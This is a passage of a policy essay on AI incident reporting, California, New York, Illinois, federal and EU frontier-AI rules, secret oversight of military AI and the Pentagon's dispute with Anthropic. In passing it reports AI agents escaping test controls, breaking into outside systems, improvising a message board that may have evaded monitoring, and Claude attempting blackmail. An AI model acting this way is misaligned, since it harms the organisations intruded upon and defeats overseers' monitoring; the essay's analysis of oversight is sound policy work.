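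The reply is convincing about the quality of voluntary reports, but it doesn't remove the risk that companies will publish even less. A legal duty to report deals with both problems better than leniency, provided regulators can detect or punish concealment. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

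That assurance lowers D only slightly, because a company may still have to pay a fine for the failure it reports. Full immunity would lower D much further, but it would let a careless company escape punishment by reporting its failures. A middle course would protect prompt reports of near misses, keep penalties for serious harm and punish concealment most heavily.

It is too early to know whether the inquiries have reduced disclosure. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But at that time the FTC had not confirmed its investigation, and the Commission's requests were not public.

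### Comparing reports from China and the democracies

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI. But a duty to report to the state does not necessarily make incidents public. China's latest safety framework, for instance, names no developers in its passage on incidents. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around test controls in a British government environment. If the same thing happened inside Moonshot, the company and Chinese officials would decide whether to disclose it.

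A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none occurred if they would probably go unreported anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a Chinese laboratory had a serious incident last year. If such an incident would become public 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

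Counting reports can even reverse the true order. Imagine that an open country has 20 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes three-quarters of those, which makes 12 public reports. A closed country has 60, detects half and publishes a tenth of those, which makes three. The open country would appear four times as dangerous although it had a third as many incidents. (These numbers are invented.)

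Chinese laboratories may really have had fewer escapes than American ones. Matt Sheehan estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, so its developers can run fewer agents, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The Chinese laboratories' silence doesn't prove that they hid escapes or that their systems were safe.

Reported incidents also increase when laboratories search more thoroughly. After its agents reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned its records and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first scan. Anthropic found its four known incidents again and no others as serious. A less careful laboratory that never searched would report nothing, and one that has just improved its monitoring may report more incidents even as it becomes safer.

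METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. If companies used the same definitions and recorded how many agents they ran, analysts could compare incident rates within the democracies. Including China would also require a way to check the Chinese figures.

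## What legislatures and regulators did when the race argument was made

Between 2024 and 2026, several legislatures required AI companies to report serious incidents to officials, although the White House and many executives warned that strict rules would help China. The race argument did not stop these disclosure laws, but most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check or stop a developer were removed or rejected. Fear of China is only one possible reason.

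### California's two bills

SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, was an unusually ambitious attempt to regulate frontier models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and at least $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut down a dangerous model completely, including modified copies of it. They would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours, and firms that rented out computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

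Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also worried that it might curtail innovation. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, so it has little to do with the race. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, which suggests that people could reject it without caring about America's lead.

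Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). When the legislature passed the bill, the race argument was more prominent than it had been at the time of the veto, because Vance had since given his Paris speech and the White House had published a plan that called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation".

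But the new law required much less. It left out the shutdown requirement and the duties of computing firms. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, so a company only has to disclose whether it used one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

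An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed both provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

If the race argument explained these cuts, legislators should have cut the provisions that slow developers down. Cutting outside evaluation fits that explanation, because a company may have to wait for the result. But a fine doesn't delay a company that obeys the law, and protecting an employee who reports a danger hardly delays a training run. New York's wish to match California can explain the smaller fines but not the loss of whistleblower protection, since California's SB 53 includes that protection.

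Ordinary lobbying probably explains more of what legislatures and regulators did than the race argument does. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Hochul asked for a weaker bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. Supporters of regulation were organised too. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's source, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* mentions a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. The two explanations overlap, because lobbyists can use the race argument.

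By June 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of the largest developers. California and New York had dropped that requirement, but Illinois kept it while facing the same foreign rival.

One choice by New York lawmakers gives critics a fair complaint about competition. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, probably because of DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. Lawmakers removed that provision. Now only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties in New York and California. A Chinese company below that threshold could therefore offer a cheap but capable model in New York with fewer obligations than OpenAI has.

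### Who must tell whom, and when

The table lists the main duties, with details from CSIS, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The Great American AI Act is a draft for Congress. The European row combines the AI Act with the voluntary code that explains how to comply with it.

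| Measure | Who has the fullest duties | What they publish | What they tell officials or auditors | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; risks from internal use every three months | $1 million per violation |
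| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | Serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Serious incidents (15 days in CSIS's account, 72 hours in the Forum's); full access for auditors | $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; audits every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
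| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that officials designate | A safety framework, often shortened | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the American measures makes a company wait for government approval before releasing a model, and a company can publish its report on the day of release. Premise 3 of the race argument, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, is therefore hard to apply to these measures. Audits take staff time, but even the draft's six-monthly audits check a company's practices on a schedule, without delaying individual releases.

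A company with $10 billion in yearly sales would risk a fine of $1 million, or 0.01% of its sales, for hiding something under SB 53, and $300 million under the European law. If admitting a failure would cost the company $20 million in lost business and lawsuits, a $1 million fine would give it little reason to report, even if officials were certain to find out. The federal draft counts each day separately, so hiding an incident for 60 days could cost up to $60 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the state laws may still be stricter, because a court might find several violations in one day.

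OpenAI told the public about the break-in at Hugging Face within about two days of connecting its agents to it, roughly two weeks before California's reporting deadline. A reporting law could have made more difference to the warnings in May and June, which the company kept to itself. But the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it caused harm such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent's improvised message board was deception. The federal draft would drop the requirement of actual harm, which would help to catch near misses, but it also leaves out the clause on deception.

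### The campaign to block state laws

The clearest test of the race argument was in Congress, where it failed to persuade. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to a large budget bill, then tried to save it by shortening it to five years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders later dropped a similar ban from a defence bill.

Appeals to national competition weren't strong enough to overcome senators' objections to the ban, even among members of the president's own party. But the vote doesn't show what senators thought about China, because a senator could want America to win and still object to overriding state laws on child safety or fraud, or to putting the ban in a budget bill.

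In December 2025, Trump used his existing powers to issue an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the order pressures states but leaves their laws in force. In March 2026, the White House also sent Congress a short framework for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

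### What the executive did without a new law

The Trump administration became less opposed to regulation after Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, alarmed officials. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order so that future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

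Under the order Trump issued in June, companies could choose whether to give the government access to models before release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The government had rejected compulsory testing as too great a burden, but on 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who weren't American citizens from using two leading American models, Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable. According to the magazine Persuasion, Anthropic had to disable both models as a result. No state law had done anything comparable.

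This episode shows that officials can still intervene under "light regulation". When no law sets out how to handle a dangerous model, they can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and companies can't easily predict when they will. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, argued that the Fable incident showed the need to manage such risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". A statute would also give the company a standard to cite if it thought officials had gone too far. An administration could reply that it needs to act faster than rule-making allows. That is a good reason to give officials emergency powers, but legislators could define those powers in advance and require officials to explain their use afterwards.

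### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). He signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.

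The Accord says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
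3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). But it creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

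On paper, the Accord promises an outside auditor for every signatory, which California and New York removed from their laws. It also came together quickly, an advantage for anyone who fears that legislatures are too slow for AI. The Accord was formed about 11 weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, while New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

The Accord and the Great American AI Act differ in what happens when a company breaks its word. Suppose an auditor finds that managers have been ignoring their own alarms. Under the Accord, the auditor tells a committee of the board. If the directors do nothing, no court can order them to act, and they don't have to tell the public or the government. Under the Act, federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction and fines, and the head of CAISI could order another audit. Congress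 could also amend the Act's rules if they proved too weak, while only the president and the companies decide what becomes of the Accord.

Managers could realistically ignore warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The second layer of control wouldn't help much if executives could overrule the team that ran it.

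State law can make a company's promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from lying about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. If a signatory writes the outside auditor into its framework and then falsely claims to have used one, the state could fine it. This protection depends on what the company chooses to write in its framework and on whether SB 53 survives federal attempts to override it.

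The Accord didn't reduce the competition with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down proposals to cooperate at about the same time, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most detailed plan for frontier models began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and then every six months. The auditor would judge both whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate.

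In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, but the ban would probably suspend most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The line between development and use is also hard to draw, for instance when a state's chatbot law requires a company to train its model differently.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted a narrower ban on state laws and stronger federal powers.

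In July the frontier provisions became a separate bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 19 November Trahan announced a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

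The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats the veto threat as a reason for Congress to write a light law that deals with the main concerns. That is sensible advice about what can pass in 2027, but it doesn't show that a light law would be enough.

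### European powers, delays and exclusions

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act covers more models and a broader range of harms, and requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The accompanying code also calls for outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find a suitable expert. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that part of the code, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

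Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model for that purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the company to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Companies that refuse to cooperate can face the same fines as those that break the underlying rules. The Commission doesn't normally approve models before release, so these powers work mainly after it learns of a problem.

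European governments have softened other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It presented the delay as part of a programme to make European business more competitive, but it also proposed it because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The proposal is weak evidence that the race forces Europe to abandon oversight, because it kept the main duties on frontier models, which are the rules that matter most to the race.

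CSIS reports that national governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers from the start of negotiations, long before Trump's second term. It also reports that even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered a compulsory shutdown mechanism.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. EU treaties leave national security to member states. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still follow the Act for the civilian version. But if it builds a system only for an intelligence agency, the Commission has no power under the Act to inspect that system.

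### The case for light rules

Supporters of light rules have good arguments that don't depend on China. Compliance costs money, and a large company can afford it more easily than a new competitor can. The state laws largely meet this objection by limiting their most extensive requirements to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CSIS finds that leading developers already do much of what the laws require, so the extra cost should be modest.

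The same fact suggests that the laws add only a little safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. Still, a law prevents a company from quietly dropping a precaution when a competitor gets ahead. Race models predict that companies will be tempted to do this, and a voluntary policy does little to stop them.

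Another objection is that legislatures write rules for last year's technology. For example, a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also can't easily tell which models exceed the threshold, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three did, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, but that count is probably too low.

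Legislators can let officials update the rules. The European AI Office can designate a smaller model as a serious risk, and the federal draft would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. This makes regulation faster but moves decisions away from elected legislators. California considered a compromise in which the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature before applying the rules to smaller developers. CSIS judges that this would have been slower but more democratic than the European method.

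The complaint about conflicting state laws is partly right. A company may have 15 days to report an incident in one state and 72 hours in another, and definitions differ too. But it can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, and the states have moved closer together. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes Hochul describing the act as "creating a unified benchmark" with California. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, New York's new AI office can also accept federal standards for reporting incidents. A good national law would solve the problem, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

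### Reporting to a regulator in confidence

Supporters of light rules also worry that disclosure will help China. An incident report may reveal what a model can do, how it got past its controls and which security flaw it used. Confidential reporting deals with much of this problem by making some information public and giving the rest only to the government. Under SB 53, a company publishes a safety framework with trade secrets and security details removed. It sends incident reports and its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents without identifying the companies.

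The federal draft would let regulators learn more because its auditors could read unredacted material, though a company could limit how they handled it. Officials could then discover that a developer's tests were poor without publishing details of its model.

This kind of secrecy still carries some risk, because a single office holding reports of the most serious failures at every leading American laboratory would be an attractive target for foreign spies. California's emergency office would need much better security than is usual for an agency that mostly plans for fires and earthquakes.

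The public loses more, because citizens can't tell whether the regulator acted on a report or filed it away. Other developers may repeat a mistake that officials already know about, and the victims of an intrusion may not learn who was responsible. If Anthropic had reported Claude's attempted blackmail only to a regulator, Representative Dunn would probably never have heard of it. Yearly totals help a little, but the law covers so few companies that officials may have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them.

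A confidential system also partly resembles China's, in which companies report incidents to the state and the state decides what the public may know. The main difference is that American legislators can question the regulator, a court can review its decisions, and an employee who thinks the regulator has suppressed a report may have legal protection for speaking up. These checks work only if someone outside the regulator has reason to suspect a problem.

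Limiting how long reports stay secret would recover some of what the public loses. By most estimates, Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, so a description of what an American model could do should be much less useful to a Chinese rival after a year. A law could require regulators to publish each report then, leaving out any security flaws not yet fixed. Voters would learn, though late, what the company reported and what the regulator did about it.

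## Oversight of military and intelligence AI under secrecy

The American state laws and the EU's AI Act mostly concern AI that companies offer to the public. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use many of the same models in ways that reporters, customers and most legislators can't observe. Democracies have overseen secret programmes before by letting a few representatives see classified information. AI makes this oversight harder because the people running a secret programme may not understand how its systems produce their outputs.

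### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, calls this problem the double black box. She described it in a 2025 book and in an interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The outer box is official secrecy, which hides a programme from the public and most officials. The inner box is the AI, whose designers often can't explain why it produced one target or conclusion rather than another.

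Deeks asks whether officials act lawfully and competently, whether they have to justify their decisions, and whether anyone can hold them responsible. She chose these tests because people who disagree about whether to build a weapon may still agree about how a government should decide.

Congress is the strongest check because it controls spending and can pass laws and hold hearings, but it has to know what to ask about. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice lists facts that legislators might never learn: why an AI weapon failed, how much it did without a human, whether it contributed to civilian deaths, and whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. Deeks also worries that an automated cyber weapon could respond to an intrusion and start an armed conflict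 before Congress could vote on it.

Deeks expects little from the courts. The most promising is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which already sees classified material when it reviews surveillance applications. Its judges could ask how an AI tool contributed to the government's suspicions about someone, but Patel doubts they would demand training data and error rates unless Congress required agencies to supply them.

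Agency lawyers have access to secret programs, but Deeks suspects that they often see an AI system only after the agency has bought it. By then engineers have made choices that affect whether it obeys the law. She cites an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups with different instructions, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to decide questions like whether three seconds of speeding counts. The laws of war, which require commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, leave far more to interpretation than a speed limit does.

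Inspectors general and civil liberties offices can read secret files, but they depend on the government they inspect. Patel writes that the civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources to do this work. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The Secretary of Defense can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain sensitive operations, although Congress must then be told.

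Allies sometimes learn more about American military AI than Congress does, because armies that fight together need to know how each other's systems work. An ally could refuse to join an operation that relied on a system it distrusted. That could influence Washington even when both American parties wanted to move fast, but the discussions would be private.

Journalists can reveal that a programme exists, which is sometimes enough to change an agency's plans. Deeks's book describes two cases in which public objections had this effect. But a leaked document rarely gives reporters enough information to judge how often a system makes mistakes.

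Better methods of explaining AI would shrink the inner box. Deeks thinks the problem would remain, partly because a system can produce a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, pointed out that people do that too. She replied that Congress can question a Treasury secretary repeatedly until the answers make sense.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

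Deeks would start with a law modelled on the rules for covert action (secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge). The president would personally approve the riskiest uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then tell Congress. The law would also create a Joint Committee on AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Outside Congress, she wants an independent board of experts with access to secrets, and she wants the public to be told much more about how agencies intend to use AI.

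Most of these measures address government secrecy but not the opacity of the AI systems themselves, as Deeks concedes. Still, if legislators routinely asked why a system had picked a target, officials would have a reason to buy systems that could give some explanation. Congress could also withhold money for a system until it reached a required level of accuracy, which would not require anyone to understand its inner workings.

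Patel accepts the diagnosis but questions whether the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve and a committee can discuss, but a system that helps commanders choose targets may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which recommendations should be reported, and its members may lack the expertise to judge the reports.

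One answer is to require agencies to report changes and failures rather than each recommendation a system makes. An agency could report when it first used a system to select targets, when it reduced the human role, when errors rose above an agreed rate and when the system contributed to civilian deaths. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but someone independent would have to check the error rate.

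Patel also fears that public explanations would be boilerplate. She would add specific disclosures, including declassified court opinions and public summaries of the inventories of high-impact AI that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to keep. The government has released redacted surveillance rulings for years, so she has a fair case that it could disclose more about AI.

The expert board is vulnerable to a president who removes its members. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch, as a possible model. Trump removed that board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without enough members to act.

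### Representatives who may see the secrets

Congress has several oversight tools that work without publicity. Its intelligence and armed services committees question officials in closed sessions, helped by staff with security clearances. Some laws require the executive branch to notify the committees of particular events. Congress also votes on secret spending through classified annexes to public bills, and it relies on inspectors general and weapons testers to examine what its members can't.

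The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, is the closest precedent for Deeks's proposed committee. It had nine members from each chamber and a specialist staff, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills directly to both chambers. Its long public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 gave Americans far more information about the danger than the commission had volunteered.

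But the committee usually wanted more nuclear technology. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, and several represented states with large nuclear sites. They sometimes pushed the commission to go faster than it wished. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the industry it was supposed to watch, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A Joint Committee on AI could also end up promoting the industry it oversees if legislators from states with data centres and defence contractors filled its seats, especially as both parties see AI as a contest with China.

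Intelligence oversight failed because the few senior legislators who informally supervised the CIA until the 1970s often avoided asking questions. Senator Leverett Saltonstall admitted in 1956 that he would personally rather not know some things about the agency. A Senate investigation set up in 1975 under Frank Church found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and that telegraph companies had secretly given the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of messages for about 30 years.

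Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, requiring court approval for much surveillance inside the United States. These reforms gave overseers a right to information, but officials could still withhold it. In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA's director not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

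A later case is closer to the problem of overseeing AI. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a handful of legislators that it was intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules forbade. The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in December 2005.

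Rockefeller knew about the programme but still couldn't oversee it. A senator told in a classified briefing that an AI system is "95% accurate" would have a similar problem without someone who could ask how the testers measured accuracy and on which targets. Technical staff with security clearances are therefore as important as the duty to notify legislators.

### What the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress

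The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Patel notes, the directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who is responsible for an unlawful attack.

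The directive is an internal rule, so a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though Congress has required notice of changes. The table shows the main statutory duties that could bring military or intelligence AI to legislators' attention.

| Event | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The intelligence committees, or only eight leading members in extraordinary cases | Normally before it starts |
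| Sending forces into hostilities | Leaders of both chambers | Within 48 hours |
| A sensitive military cyber operation | The defence committees | Within 48 hours |
| A change to Directive 3000.09 (section 251 of the 2024 defence act) | The defence committees | Within 30 days |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (section 1066 of the 2025 defence act) | The defence committees | Yearly until the end of 2029 |

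The duties in the top three rows apply whether or not anyone used AI, so a notice could comply with the law without mentioning AI. The yearly report concerns AI, but systems that only recommend targets fall outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, spending seconds on each, still counts as the person selecting the targets.

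The other AI provisions in the defence acts mostly call for studies or set out principles. The 2025 act declares that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear launches, a weaker measure than the ban Deeks wants. The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

The Pentagon has meanwhile put more emphasis on speed. In its January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to make new commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board to remove internal rules that blocked this. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. This is an unusually explicit acceptance of risk, and it comes from the more open of the two leading AI powers. A yearly report also looks slow at this pace, since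 a model adopted in January could have several successors by December.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has shrunk too, from 94 people to 46. Hegseth cut it in May 2025, saying that it duplicated work the armed services already did. Congress created the director's position in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. The director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, and a large weapons programme can't enter full production until the director's report on it is finished.

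Some of the work was probably duplicated, but the office's independence is most useful when a service badly wants a weapon. AI also gives the office more to examine, because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed its tests. The rule about full production applies only to large programmes, so a cheap drone could reach the battlefield in large numbers without an independent report.

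### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The stated reason is that the Pentagon's purchasing system can't keep up with technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

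Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a one-page memo of 30 November required officials to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The instructions were therefore due almost four weeks before the deadline for consulting Congress, which would have to authorise the command.

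The memo also says that if Congress passes no law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may be ordinary contingency planning, since a secretary already has wide powers to reorganise work. But a new combatant command with its own purchasing powers needs legislation, and delegation could create much of the same organisation before legislators agree to it.

Congress still has ways to slow or shape the plan. The Senate must confirm a four-star commander. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was to come from a budget bill that might not pass. Legislators could make the money conditional on independent testing or on faster reports about autonomous weapons. Their bargaining would rely partly on the press, since the public knows about the memo only because a reporter obtained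 it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest public argument in 2026 about limits on military AI started with a contract. The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

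The January order that followed from Hegseth's strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

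President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could instead have let the contract lapse or bought from another company.

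Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite results.

In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She called the government's evidence "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them.

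On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks they thought the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

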